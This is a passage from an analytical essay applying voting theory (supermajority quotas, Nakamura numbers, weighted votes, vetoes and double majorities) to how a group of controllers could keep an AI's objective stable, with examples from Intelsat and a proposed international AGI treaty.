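The derivation of the 64% figure starts with any plane through the average ideal point. Measuring each voter's position along a line perpendicular to that plane gives a distribution of voters on the line. A theorem by András Prékopa and Christer Borell, which Caplin and Nalebuff use in their 1991 proof, guarantees that this distribution is still log-concave. *A generalization of Grünbaum's inequality in RCD(0,N)-spaces* (2024) points out that it is then enough to prove the bound in one dimension. The number of dimensions therefore has no effect on the limit.

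Let F(x) be the share of voters at or below position x. If the density of voters is log-concave, ln F is concave, so its value at the average position is at least its average over all voters. That average is −1, because F rises evenly from 0 to 1 when voters are listed in order of position, and the natural logarithm averages −1 over that range. F at the average position is therefore at least 1/e, or about 36.8%. The same bound holds for the share of voters on the other side, so neither side can have more than about 63.2%.

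This also explains why a 64% quota rules out cycles, as Caplin and Nalebuff proved in 1988. If the mean voter does not prefer a proposal to the status quo, at least 36.8% of the voters don't either, and the proposal fails. The mean voter therefore prefers every change that passes. A series of such changes cannot return to its start, because the mean voter's preferences are consistent. In Nakamura's theorem, a cycle is impossible because some controller belongs to every coalition involved. The mean voter plays the same role here, but is hypothetical and has no veto.

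For some distributions the limit is lower. Suppose the ideal points lie evenly over a triangle. A line through its centre, parallel to one side, cuts off a smaller triangle with two thirds of the height and two thirds of the width, and so with 4/9 of the voters. The other 5/9, or 55.6%, are on the other side. In d dimensions the corresponding share is

1 − (d/(d + 1))^d.

Branko Grünbaum and Preston Hammer independently proved that no convex shape with voters spread evenly across it gives a larger share than this. If all the voters in the triangle were at its corners, the share would be two thirds, so the voters in between make a smaller majority sufficient.

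The formula for an even spread is not quite right for all concave densities. For those, d + 1 takes the place of d, and the bound becomes

1 − ((d + 1)/(d + 2))^(d + 1).

This follows from a more general bound that Nagy and colleagues credit to Caplin and Nalebuff, and it can also be explained geometrically. If we draw a concave density as a hill above the set of ideal points, the hill is a convex solid with one extra dimension. Projecting an even spread over this solid back onto the set gives the original density, so the bound for an even spread in d + 1 dimensions applies.

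| Dimensions | Any distribution, deepest point | Concave density, mean voter | Even spread over a convex set, mean voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55.6% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 59.0% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 63.0% | 63.0% |

The quota must exceed the figure in the table. On a line, the median voter's ideal point never has a score above 50%, so the mean can be a worse choice than the median when the density is concave.

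The guarantee for the mean voter is weaker when extreme views are common. If the share of voters further than a distance r from the centre falls only in proportion to 1/r², much slower than for a bell curve, the general bound on the mean's score can rise from 63.2% to 75%. Without any condition on the distribution, the mean may be a very poor choice. Suppose nine of ten controllers want a speed of 0 and one wants 1. The mean is 0.1, and nine would vote to reduce it, so its score is 90%. Nagy and colleagues remark that the mean also always meets the centerpoint bound, but that bound is 50% in one dimension.

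### Separated camps

An electorate of millions can still fail Caplin and Nalebuff's condition. If 100 million voters formed the four equal camps of caution, speed, openness and privacy, stability would require more than 75% of the votes, the same as for 100 controllers. In general, d + 1 such camps raise the requirement to Greenberg's figure, however many voters each camp has.

However, the camps have to be far apart compared with the spread within each one. Suppose three equal camps are centred on the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the ideal points in each camp are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in every direction. By symmetry, the centre of the triangle is a deepest point, and we can calculate its score from the normal distribution.

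| Distance between camps, in standard deviations | Score of the centre |
|---|---|
| 2 | 52.0% |
| 4 | 58.7% |
| 6 | 63.9% |
| 8 | 66.0% |

When the camps are four standard deviations apart, the density already has three distinct peaks and is not log-concave, but a quota of 64% is still comfortably enough. Caplin and Nalebuff's condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. In a plane, the score cannot exceed 66.7%, so violating the condition can raise it only slightly above 64%. With eleven such camps in ten dimensions, the score is at least 82% when the camps are 20 standard deviations apart.

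If voters form two camps and the members of each share an ideal point, the effective dimension is only one and 51% of the votes is enough for stability. For the same reason, k tight camps never require much more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. A public split into two hostile parties may therefore be easier to stabilise than one with many smaller factions with different aims.

*The Instability of Instability* (Tovey, 1991) discusses estimates of United States senators' positions in 1985, which show two large opposing peaks and a smaller one between them. The estimates do not look like a sample from a concave density, but they look roughly consistent with a *centred* distribution, in which fewer than half of the voters lie beyond any plane that misses the centre. The centre of such a distribution has a score of 50%. Tovey knew of no statistical test for whether a distribution is centred, so the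 claim rests on how the data look.

Simple majority rule can be stable even when voters form camps at the corners of a simplex, if the vote concerns only a few combinations of issues. Crès and Ünver assume that candidates compete along a small number of ideological dimensions, each combining many issues. They place n + 1 voters at the corners of a simplex in n dimensions, which is Greenberg's worst case, and project their ideal points onto a randomly chosen space of one or more ideological dimensions. As n grows, the projected points become almost symmetrical around their average, and a simple majority becomes enough to keep the mean voter's position stable. The result requires every direction to be equally likely. Somebody who could choose the combinations of issues might pick ones that keep three of the camps apart.

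### From a distribution to actual voters

Caplin and Nalebuff's bounds apply to a smooth density, but real voters are a finite set of points. Tovey proves that if 22 voters' ideal points in a plane are drawn independently from any distribution without special alignments, the probability that simple majority rule has a core is below 1%. This holds even if the distribution is symmetrical, because small imbalances in the sample almost always give some majority a reason to move.

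These imbalances shrink as the number of voters grows. If the number of dimensions stays fixed, the lowest score in the sample converges to the lowest score in the distribution. For a centred distribution, any fixed quota above 50%, such as 51%, will therefore almost certainly leave a stable objective once there are enough voters.

The radius of the yolk limits how far outwards one majority vote can take the objective. Under somewhat stricter conditions, Tovey also proves that as the number of voters grows, this radius converges to its value for the distribution they are drawn from. That value is zero if the distribution is centred, so an agenda-setter in a large, centred electorate needs a long series of votes to take the AI's objective far from the middle. The radius may not converge if voters form separate camps. For example, if each voter is equally likely to be at any corner of a square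 with sides of length 1, the radius keeps varying between about 0.29 and 0.5 however many voters there are.

How many voters are enough depends on the number of dimensions. A standard result in statistical learning theory is that, over all possible dividing planes at once, the difference between the shares in a sample and in the distribution is of order

√(d/n).

This is partly because the sample's average misses the true centre by a distance of order 1/√n in each direction, and these errors combine to √(d/n) over d directions. More than half of the voters then gain from a move towards the sample's average.

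If voters' ideal objectives follow a symmetrical bell curve, the normal distribution gives the approximate share of voters who gain from a small move from the true centre towards the voters' average. With 10,000 voters, the share is 51.3% in ten dimensions and 62.4% in a thousand. With a thousand voters and a thousand dimensions, it is 84%. Moves in other directions may attract even more support. A formula that J. G. Wendel published in 1962 implies that with twice as many voters as dimensions, there is an even chance that some move away from the true centre would benefit every voter. The voters might do better with a different objective, such as their own average, but in many dimensions this helps only if there are far more voters than dimensions.

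Suppose a million people control an AI, their disagreements have ten dimensions, and their ideal points are a random sample from a uniform distribution over a convex set. The bound for the distribution is 61.4%, and √(10/1,000,000) is about 0.3 percentage points. A quota of 640,000 votes should therefore leave a stable objective, whereas Greenberg's guarantee requires 909,091. Blocking a change would take 360,001 people under the lower quota but only 90,910 under the higher one.

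If the same million people disagreed in a thousand dimensions, the sampling error would be about 3 percentage points, and 64% would no longer have a safe margin above the limit of 63.2%. Two thirds would be a more cautious choice. As a rough guide, the sampling error √(d/n) falls below the margin of a two-thirds quota once there are about 840 voters per dimension, while a 64% quota needs about 16,000 per dimension. (The true error may be a few times larger or smaller than √(d/n).)

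The 64% rule does not help five governments that control an AI together. With five votes, a 64% quota means four votes, which Greenberg's theorem already guarantees to be stable in up to three dimensions. If the governments disagree in four or more independent directions, they need unanimity to guarantee stability. This holds even if each government represents millions of citizens with smoothly varying opinions, because only the governments' five ideal points count in the vote.

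Crès and Tvede draw the ideal points of a fixed number of voters at random from the surface of a sphere. As the number of dimensions grows, the directions from the centre to any two voters become almost perpendicular. All the voters then lie on one side of some plane through the centre, so they would vote unanimously to move away from the centre, even though it is the exact middle of the distribution they came from.

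### Cycles on a list of options

Large electorates that choose from a list might also avoid instability with a small supermajority. Balasko and Crès (1997), in *The Probability of Condorcet Cycles and Super-Majority Rules*, conclude that cycles become rare once the quota is above 53%. With m options there are m! possible rankings, and the model treats every way of dividing the electorate among those rankings as equally likely. For a quota share τ, the probability of a cycle is then at most

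m! × ((1 − τ)/0.4714)^(m!).

Because m! is also the exponent, this bound falls extremely fast for long lists. With six options and a quota of 54%, it is about 0.000016. For shorter lists at this quota, the bound is useless. MacIver points out in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?* that it is about 5.2 for three options, 13.3 for four and 6.4 for five, all above the maximum possible probability of 1.

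MacIver therefore simulated elections under the same assumption. About 6% of elections with three options had a majority cycle, and about a quarter of these cycles remained at a quota of 54%. To keep cycles below one election in a thousand, the quota had to be 59% for three options and 57% for four. These quotas are well below the two thirds and three quarters needed to guarantee that no cycle occurs.

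The assumption behind these numbers is hard to defend for an AI's controllers. It leaves out the possibility that people who like one cautious constitution will also like another, or that large groups share a ranking. *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules* (Tovey, 1997) also shows that supermajority cycles become rare in this type of model for the disappointing reason that there are hardly any supermajorities.

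With seven constitutions, there are 5,040 rankings. If every division of the electorate among these rankings is equally likely, the share of voters who prefer one given constitution to another has an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. A majority of 54% is then more than five standard deviations from the average. A cycle would require several such majorities, and even one is very unlikely. Practically every constitution on the list is therefore stable, so if the controllers had picked the AI's first constitution at random, they would almost certainly be unable to replace it.

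## Reluctance to change, and what a high quota keeps in place

The third premise of the argument for near-unanimity is that controllers vote for any change from which they gain, however little. When the objective has many dimensions, the argument relies on some very small gains. Suppose 100 controllers divide a total weight of 1 among 100 values. Each controller wants all the weight on a different value, and every value now has a weight of 0.01. With a quota of 99, these weights are not stable, because any 99 controllers can vote to divide the remaining value's weight among their own values. But this brings the objective only 0.005% closer to each of their ideal points. Even if 51 controllers moved all the weight to their own values, the objective would be only 0.5% closer to each of their ideal points. If every controller ignored gains of 0.5% or less, the equal weights would be stable under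 simple majority rule.

### A cone of acceptable changes

Crès and Tvede measure a controller's reluctance to change by an angle, α. The directions from the current objective to all the objectives the controller would vote for instead must lie inside a cone, each at an angle of less than α to the cone's axis. With ordinary Euclidean preferences, α is 90°, because a controller supports small steps in any direction that leads even slightly towards their ideal point. With a smaller α, the controller supports only changes that lead more directly towards what they want, and at 0° they support no change at all.

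Their theorem says that simple majority rule has a stable outcome in d dimensions if every voter's angle satisfies

α < arcsin √((d + 1)/(2d)).

The limit is 60° in two dimensions, 54.7° in three and 47.9° in ten. It never falls below 45°, so voters with an angle smaller than 45° have a stable outcome in any number of dimensions, even if their preferences aren't convex.

The proof starts like the general proof of Greenberg's theorem. If no objective were stable, some objective x would be a mixture of its own replacements, so the arrows from x to those replacements would surround it. Any two majorities share a member, who would vote for both of their replacements. Both arrows therefore lie in that voter's cone, and the angle between them is less than 2α.

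In a plane, three arrows that surround a point divide 360° among them, so at least two neighbouring arrows are 120° or more apart. If two arrows are enough, they are 180° apart. Both cases are impossible if α is below 60°. In three dimensions, the most even arrangement is the four arrows from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners. They are 109.5° apart, so the limit is half of that, 54.7°. For the general formula, Crès and Tvede use Heinrich Jung's 1901 theorem about the smallest ball that can hold a set of a given width. The 45° limit is simpler to explain, because if every two arrows are less than 90° apart, they all point partly in the same direction as the first one and cannot surround x.

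Three voters are enough to show that the limit in a plane cannot be higher than 60°. The *Fermat point* of the triangle formed by the ideal points of partners A, B and C is the point with the smallest total distance to all three. It lies at about (0.21, 0.21), and the lines from it to the ideal points are 120° apart. If the objective is there, the best joint proposal for B and C is (0.5, 0.5), which reduces each one's distance from 0.82 to 0.71 (13.4%). A and either of the others can get only about 10% closer. If the partners vote only for changes that bring the objective more than 13.4% closer, no two of them will replace the Fermat point, and simple majority rule is stable. Crès and Tvede conjecture that this is the worst case and that 60° is enough in any number of dimensions.

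In one of their interpretations, α reflects how reluctant voters are to consider alternatives. Suppose a voter supports a new objective only if its distance from their ideal point, multiplied by 1 + γ, is less than the current objective's distance. Then α = arcsin(1/(1 + γ)), so α is below 45° when γ is above 0.41. Voters this reluctant reject any change that doesn't bring the objective at least 29% closer to their ideal point. The controllers of an AI may be much less reluctant.

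### A little reluctance and a supermajority

Crès and Tvede prove their theorem only for simple majority rule, but a counting argument that is not in their paper extends it to higher quotas. Suppose again that x is a mixture of its own replacements. If we scale every arrow to length 1, we can give the arrows weights that add up to 1 and make them cancel out. Now take one controller, who supports replacements with a total weight of w. Along the axis of this controller's cone, each of the supported arrows points forwards by more than cos α, and each of the others points backwards by at most 1. They can cancel out only if

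w cos α < 1 − w,

so w is less than 1/(1 + cos α). As this is true of every controller, at least one of the replacements has the support of less than that share of the controllers. In any number of dimensions, a quota rule therefore guarantees a stable objective if

q/n ≥ 1/(1 + cos α).

The table applies this to 100 controllers with Euclidean preferences. The last row uses Crès and Tvede's own theorem, which is stronger when reluctance is high.

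| Gains that controllers ignore (reduction in distance) | α | Safe quota in any number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90° | 100 |
| up to 0.1% | 87.4° | 96 |
| up to 1% | 81.9° | 88 |
| up to 5% | 71.8° | 77 |
| up to 10% | 64.2° | 70 |
| up to 20% | 53.1° | 63 |
| up to 30% | 44.4° | 51 |

If controllers have no reluctance to change, only unanimity is safe, which also follows from Greenberg's theorem for 100 controllers and 99 or more dimensions. But if controllers ignore gains of up to 1%, 88 votes are enough even if the objective has a million dimensions. When there are only a few dimensions, Greenberg's quota may be lower, and the controllers can then use it instead. Once the number of dimensions is large, the case for near-unanimity therefore depends much more on the third premise than on the exact number.

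### Voters who pull in different directions

The limits so far protect against the worst possible arrangement of ideal points. For the random voters on a sphere from the previous section, Crès and Tvede find that extra dimensions help. As the number of dimensions grows, the average ideal point of m such voters is stable under simple majority rule with probability one if

α < arccos √(1/(m + 1)).

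The limit is 65.9° for five voters and 84.3° for 99. In terms of distance, five voters must ignore gains of up to 8.7%, while 99 voters must ignore gains of only up to 0.5%.

Without reluctance, these voters would all agree to leave the centre of the sphere, although their aims are almost perpendicular. But because their aims are almost perpendicular, the members of a large coalition gain little by moving together. If 50 of the 99 voters move the objective from the overall average towards their own average, the move is 84.3° away from the direction each of them wants. Crès and Tvede also prove that when the numbers of voters and dimensions both grow without limit, any α below 90° makes the centre stable, whatever share of the votes the quota requires.

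In two dimensions, random voters need a similar amount of reluctance if there are enough of them. In simulations with ideal points on a circle, the mean ideal point was stable up to an average angle of 72° with 50 voters and 82° with 300. These angles correspond to gains of 5% and 1%.

If the members instead form three equal camps whose ideal points are equally far apart, those points form a triangle, even if the AI's objective has a thousand dimensions. For control to be stable under simple majority rule, members must then ignore gains of up to 13.4%, and adding more members to each camp does not reduce this figure.

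### Ideal points known only roughly

Martin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by assuming imprecise information. In their model, a planner knows each voter's ideal point only to within a distance δ. The planner replaces an objective only if every member of some winning coalition would prefer the new one, wherever in that range their true ideal point lies. Each winning coalition's hull then grows by δ in every direction, and the core is the overlap of these larger hulls.

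This core is non-empty exactly when δ is at least the radius of the *generalised yolk*, the smallest ball that meets the convex hull of every winning coalition. The condition applies to any voting rule, including rules with unequal votes. Under simple majority rule, the ball is the ordinary yolk. For A, B and C, it is the circle inscribed in their triangle, with centre (0.29, 0.29) and radius 0.29. If the planner's uncertainty equals this radius, the centre is the only stable objective. Greater uncertainty makes other objectives stable too.

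The same test shows how little uncertainty is enough in Greenberg's worst case. Suppose there are d + 1 equal camps, one at zero and one for each weight, and the quota is exactly d/(d+1) of the votes, just too low for a guarantee. The generalised yolk is then the ball inscribed in the simplex, and its radius is

1/(d + √d).

For the camps of caution, speed, openness and privacy, this is 0.21. It is 0.08 with ten weights and 0.001 with a thousand. With a thousand weights, raising the quota above 1,000/1,001 protects the controllers only from changes they would be unsure they wanted if they were uncertain of their ideal weights by 0.001.

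A controller who knows only roughly where their ideal point is will still support a tiny step straight towards it, but they will oppose steps that go mostly sideways, because those might lead away from the true ideal point. The cone of directions they support is therefore wide when the objective is far from their ideal point and narrows as it gets closer.

A fixed threshold does block small steps. Tovey (1992), in *Dynamical Convergence in the Euclidean Spatial Model*, assumes that voters support a change only if it brings the objective closer to their ideal point by more than some distance ε. Salant and Goodstein had proposed the same rule because it fitted data on how committees vote better than the standard model did. Under simple majority rule, a core exists if ε is greater than the yolk's radius r. If ε is more than 2r, voting cannot cycle either. Every successful proposal then brings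 the objective at least ε − 2r closer to the centre of the yolk, so a series of votes that starts at distance D from the centre ends after at most

(D − r)/(ε − 2r)

votes, rounded up. If r is 0.01, voters ignore gains of up to 0.05 and the AI's first objective is 0.5 from the centre, they reach a stable objective after at most 17 successful proposals. Tovey regards it as a significant weakness of this result that voters never vote strategically.

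The threshold can be very small if many voters come from a centred distribution, because the yolk then shrinks to a point as the sample grows. Tovey uses this in *The Instability of Instability* to prove that any fixed threshold above zero makes a core almost certain once there are enough voters. Camps are again an exception, because the yolk may not shrink. In *The Almost Surely Shrinking Yolk*, Tovey (1990) places a third of the voters at each corner of an equilateral triangle, at a distance of 1 from its centre. However many voters there are, the yolk is almost certainly the inscribed circle, whose radius is 0.5. With a threshold above 0.5, voters would ignore a change that moved the outcome almost halfway from the centre to their ideal point.

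### Would an AI's controllers be reluctant?

None of these papers discusses AI, so we have to infer the answer. Controllers seem likely to be somewhat reluctant to change an AI's objective, because doing so may mean retraining and testing the system again, and they may be unable to predict how a new objective will change its behaviour. Crès and Tvede also model this kind of ambiguity. If voters know each objective's position only to within 17% of its distance from their ideal point, and support a change only when they are certain it is an improvement, their angle is 45° and simple majority rule is stable.

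High stakes could outweigh these costs. If control of the AI is worth a trillion dollars to somebody, even a 0.1% gain pays for a great deal of retraining. Measuring a gain by distance from an ideal point can also make it look smaller than it is. When 51 of the 100 controllers in the first example take all the weight for themselves, each gets only 0.5% closer to having all of it, but each one's own weight nearly doubles, from 0.01 to almost 0.02. Companies that divide an AI's computing time would surely vote for that. Relying on the percentages in the table of quotas would be unwise for choices of this kind.

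AI advisers might also make controllers less reluctant to change. One of Tovey's reasons for expecting a threshold is that voters with limited computing power cannot recognise arbitrarily small differences between options. A good adviser could recognise them, and could search huge numbers of packages for one that gives every member of a winning coalition just enough to vote for it. It could also help controllers work out more precisely what they want. Martin and colleagues note that uncertainty about ideal points makes a collective choice possible in their model, and that "too much information can be counterproductive". If advisers have these effects, a quota that was safe when the controllers wrote their charter could become unsafe as the advisers improve.

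I therefore think reluctance to change is a reason to doubt that near-unanimity is necessary. But it is a weak reason to choose a much lower quota when the controllers are few, well advised and dividing something valuable.

### What a high quota keeps in place

A quota high enough to be safe without any reluctance has its own cost, because it also protects objectives that most controllers dislike. Saari's eleven voters, at the whole numbers from 1 to 11 on a line, show how fast the core grows. With a quota of q, from six upwards, the core is the interval

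from 12 − q to q.

An objective above q has at least q controllers below it, who would all vote to lower it, and the same argument in the other direction rules out any objective below 12 − q. (Saari's text mistakenly gives the lower end as 11 − q. With a quota of seven, that would make 4 stable, although the seven controllers from 5 to 11 would all vote to raise it.) Each extra vote required widens the core by two units, so the core covers 40% of the range between the extreme ideal points at a quota of eight and 80% at a quota of ten.

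Under unanimity, the core includes every *Pareto-efficient* objective, one that cannot be changed without making some controller worse off. With these eleven controllers, that is the whole interval from 1 to 11. If the AI's objective is 1, the other ten controllers all prefer 2, but the controller at 1 can block the change. An objective of 1 is therefore as stable as the median, even though its average distance from the controllers' ideal points is 5, compared with 2.7 at the median.

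The same thing happens in two dimensions. If the four partners at the corners of the square raise their quota from three to four, the core grows from the centre to the whole square. It then includes A's favourite, even though B, C and D would all prefer to replace it with the centre.

A non-empty core therefore doesn't guarantee a good objective, and the AI's starting objective can matter more than what most controllers want. Suppose the quota for the eleven controllers is nine, so that the core runs from 3 to 9. If the AI starts at 1, any increase needs the vote of the controller at 3, who will reject a move to 5 or beyond, so the objective will end up between 3 and just below 5. If the AI starts at 11, it will end up between 7 and 9 for the same reason. Whoever sets the first objective, perhaps the developer who trained the system before the others joined, can decide which of these ranges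 the objective ends up in.

Reluctance to change also keeps objectives in place, though less than a high quota does in this example. If the eleven controllers ignore gains of up to 20%, every objective from about 5.4 to 6.6 is stable under simple majority rule. If they respond to any gain, a quota of only seven makes every objective from 5 to 7 stable.

Saari proves that raising the quota by one vote never removes an objective from the core and usually adds some. He says groups don't always use unanimity because they could then accomplish very little beyond the status quo. But he still wants a core, since without one "an outcome cannot be trusted as truly reflecting the views of the voters". As a compromise, he suggests the lowest quota that allows a robust core for the number of issues the group usually faces. As the section on typical stability showed, that quota makes a core possible but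 does not guarantee one, so controllers who follow this advice give up some safety to keep the ability to change the AI's objective.

The controllers may need to change the AI's objective because their own views change. Suppose the quota is nine of eleven controllers, the objective is 6, and new evidence moves every controller's ideal point up by three, to a range of 4 to 14. The median is now 9, and simple majority rule would move the objective there. Under the quota it stays at 6, because only eight controllers want to raise it.

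## Weighted votes, vetoes and double majorities

The fourth premise of the argument for near-unanimity is that votes are equal and no controller has a special right of veto. Joint ventures often depart from this by giving partners votes in proportion to their investment, or by requiring two separate bodies to approve a decision. Such rules can guarantee a stable objective in any number of dimensions at a quota far below unanimity, but only if they give somebody a veto.

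### One partner with a veto

Suppose a change to the AI's objective needs partner A's vote and one other. A can block any change, so A's favourite objective is stable once it is in force. This holds for any number of dimensions, even if the partners' preferences are not convex. Votes also cannot cycle, because A supports every change that passes and so prefers each new objective to the one before.

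A can use its veto to move the AI towards its own ideal point, as well as to block changes. Suppose the AI starts at (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the ideal points of B and C. A and B vote to remove the weight on openness, which gives (0.5, 0). A and C then vote to remove the weight on speed, which gives A's ideal point, (0, 0). B and C are now each 1 away from their ideal points, up from 0.71, but they cannot reverse either change without A. B would have done better to reject the first proposal, but would have needed to foresee the second to know this.

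By the hull test, no other objective is stable. The winning coalitions are A with B, A with C, and all three partners. The hulls of the two pairs are sides of the triangle, and they meet only at A's ideal point. Larger groups' ideal points are likewise usually the corners of a simplex when a few controllers disagree in many dimensions. The hulls of all winning coalitions then share only the hull of the veto players' ideal points.

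If only one controller has a veto, that hull is a single point, the controller's favourite objective. Under unanimity, the hull is the whole simplex. Both rules guarantee a stable objective, but a single veto lets its holder move the AI towards their favourite with the help of different allies each time. The others may also be unable to take the veto away, because its holder can block any change to the voting rule that needs the same majority.

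### Votes in proportion to shares

Controllers with unequal votes may have no veto player at all. Freixas and Kurz give bounds on the Nakamura number for this case. If q′ is the quota as a share of the total weight of all votes, the number is at least

1/(1 − q′), rounded up.

The proof is the same as for equal votes, with absent weight in place of absent voters. Each winning coalition leaves out at most a share 1 − q′ of the weight, so k winning coalitions can lack a common member only if k(1 − q′) is at least 1.

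A quota above d/(d+1) of the total weight is therefore safe in d dimensions, however the controllers divide the weight. This is the same share that Greenberg's theorem requires when votes are equal.

Unequal weights can lower the supermajority needed, because controllers with large weights are harder to leave out of a winning coalition. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of groups into which we can divide the controllers so that each group has at most 1 − q′ of the weight. For each group, the controllers outside it form a winning coalition. Freixas and Kurz compare this to a factory's problem of cutting pieces of various lengths from as few rods as possible. A controller's weight corresponds to the length of a piece, and the weight that a coalition can leave out corresponds to the length of a rod.

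Some of each rod may go to waste. If the largest controller has a share ω′ of the weight, we can keep adding controllers to a group as long as it has room for ω′, so the unused room is always less than ω′. Every group except perhaps the last then has more than 1 − q′ − ω′ of the weight, and the Nakamura number is at most

1/(1 − q′ − ω′), rounded up.

When every controller is small, this is close to the lower bound. The gap widens as the largest controller grows. If ω′ is greater than 1 − q′, that controller doesn't fit into any group, and they have a veto because no coalition can win without them.

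One of Freixas and Kurz's examples has ten voters, five with nine votes each and five with seven, and a quota of 60 out of 80. The lower bound on the Nakamura number is 4, which guarantees stability in two dimensions. But any eight voters have at least 62 votes, and no seven have more than 59, so the rule is the same as requiring eight out of ten equal votes. Its Nakamura number is therefore 5, which guarantees stability in three dimensions.

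### Five unequal partners

Suppose five partners have 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 of 100 votes. With a quota of 60, a winning coalition can leave out at most 40 votes. One coalition can leave out the largest partner, another the partners with 25 and 15 votes, and another the two with 10 each. These three coalitions have no common member, and two coalitions are not enough because they can leave out at most 80 votes. The Nakamura number is 3, so only one dimension is safe. (The upper bound isn't helpful here, because 1 − q′ − ω′ is zero.)

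Raising the quota by one vote, to 61, gives the largest partner a veto, because the other four have only 60 votes between them. The Nakamura number is then infinite, so the guarantee of stability now holds for any number of dimensions instead of just one.

Higher quotas give more partners a veto. The last column of the table shows what is stable if the partners' ideal points are the corners of a simplex, which requires at least four dimensions.

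| Quota | Partners with a veto | Dimensions guaranteed | Stable objectives in four or more dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 60 | none | 1 | none |
| 61 to 75 | 40 | any number | the largest partner's favourite |
| 76 to 85 | 40 and 25 | any number | the line between two ideal points |
| 86 to 90 | 40, 25 and 15 | any number | the triangle between three ideal points |
| 91 to 100 | all five | any number | the whole simplex |

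These partners cannot choose a rule that is safe in two dimensions and gives nobody a veto. Five equal partners can do so with a quota of four, which is safe even in three dimensions. Freixas and Kurz prove that among n voters without a veto player, the Nakamura number reaches its maximum of n only if all votes are equal and a change needs n − 1 of them. Five partners with unequal power and no vetoes therefore have a Nakamura number of at most 4, so their rule can be guaranteed safe in at most two dimensions. Votes of 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 with a quota of six reach that limit.

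With d dimensions, a quota above d/(d+1) gives a veto to any controller with at least 1/(d+1) of the votes. With ten dimensions, a controller needs only about 9.1% of the votes to have a veto. Parties that contribute most of the money or computing power to a joint AI project will probably want votes in proportion to their contributions. If they get them, a quota high enough for stability in many dimensions will also give them vetoes.

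A veto that depends on the size of a stake can disappear when the stake changes hands. Suppose the quota is 61 and the largest partner splits into two independent companies with 20 votes each. One winning coalition can now leave out the partners with 25 and 10 votes, a second can leave out those with 20 and 15, and a third can leave out those with 20 and 10. Nobody now has a veto, and the guarantee falls to one dimension, although the quota and the total number of votes have not changed. Freixas and Kurz prove that the lower bound is exact if every voter's weight is divided among enough equal voters. A company whose shares belong to many small, independent owners can therefore use the equal-vote formula.

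### Approval by two bodies

Controllers can also require two bodies to approve each change to the AI's objective. If the bodies share no members, the combined rule has the larger of their two Nakamura numbers.

The Nakamura number of the combined rule is the larger of the two bodies' Nakamura numbers. A winning coalition under the combined rule consists of a winning coalition from each body. Several such coalitions have no common member only if their parts in each body share no member, so there must be at least as many coalitions as the larger number. That many is enough, because we can repeat a coalition in the body that needs fewer coalitions.

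Suppose a change needs the votes of 67 out of 100 citizens and four out of five board members. The Nakamura number is 4 for the citizens (100/33, rounded up) and 5 for the board. The combined rule has the larger of the two, 5, which guarantees stability in up to three dimensions. The citizens alone would need a quota of 76 for the same guarantee. Under the joint rule, however, any two board members can block a change that all 100 citizens want.

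Adding a second body that decides by simple majority usually does not strengthen the guarantee of stability. If 51 citizens and three of five board members have to agree, both bodies have a Nakamura number of 3, so the rule guarantees stability in one dimension, just as a simple majority of the citizens would alone.

A *double majority* can also count the same voters in two ways, for example by weight and by head. Freixas and Kurz show that the Nakamura number is then at least as large as under either rule alone, and can be larger than both. Suppose five partners have 35, 35, 10, 10 and 10 votes, and a change needs 65 votes. The Nakamura number is 3, because one winning coalition can leave out all three small partners and two others can each leave out a different large one. The number is also 3 if a change needs any three of the five partners. If a change needs both 65 votes and three partners,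 no winning coalition can leave out all three small partners, so the number rises to 4 and two dimensions are safe instead of one, without giving any partner a veto.

### Intelsat and a proposed treaty

International organisations have long used weighted votes and special majorities. Intelsat, founded in 1964, built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests it as a model for a multinational project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant mental work.

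Under Intelsat's interim agreements, the United States started with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen important decisions needed the US votes plus another 12.5%. The US therefore had a veto over them, which makes the Nakamura number of this rule infinite. The European members could also block these decisions if they voted together, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them. For some of the fourteen, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not prevent them. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. The permanent agreements that replaced the interim ones in 1973 limited the US to 40% of the votes. Like the largest of the five partners, a member with 40% has a veto only if the quota is above 60%.

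Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a detailed plan for weighted voting in an AI project, including a draft treaty. The author calls it a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would have 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other members. Votes would be in proportion to equity, though companies could buy equity without getting a vote.

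Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, including those on the fundamental aspects of the AI's "model spec" (the document that describes how it should behave), need "a two-thirds majority and agreement from at least ⅔ of Founding Members".

The US has a veto over major decisions because all other members together have at most 48% of the votes. This veto makes the Nakamura number infinite, so a stable objective exists in any number of dimensions. No other member could block a change alone, since none could have more than a third of the votes.

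The stability of this proposal depends entirely on the US veto. If no country had a veto, a threshold of exactly two thirds of the weight would guarantee a Nakamura number of only 3, and requiring six of the nine founding members also gives 3. The two conditions together might give a higher number, but calculating it would require each member's weight, and the proposal doesn't divide the 15% among the other eight founders. On the published figures, the thresholds alone guarantee stability in only one dimension.

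Forethought intends the rule for major decisions to place "meaningful constraints on US power", and it does so in any single vote. The US needs the support of at least five other founders. It needs almost all of them if nobody outside the founding group supports a change, because the nine founders together have only 67% of the votes. But the US is the only veto player. If the members' ideal objectives differ in enough independent directions, the US's ideal is the only stable objective, and the US could approach it through a series of votes with different allies. The allies could prevent this by refusing changes that help them now but make a worse change possible later.

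Under the draft treaty in the same document, major decisions "are made by supermajority (⅔) vote share", with no condition about founding members. The draft also doesn't specify whether non-voting equity counts towards the total. If companies bought the whole 23% and the total excluded their equity, the US would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could change the model spec alone. A treaty of this kind would need to define the total used to calculate the two thirds.

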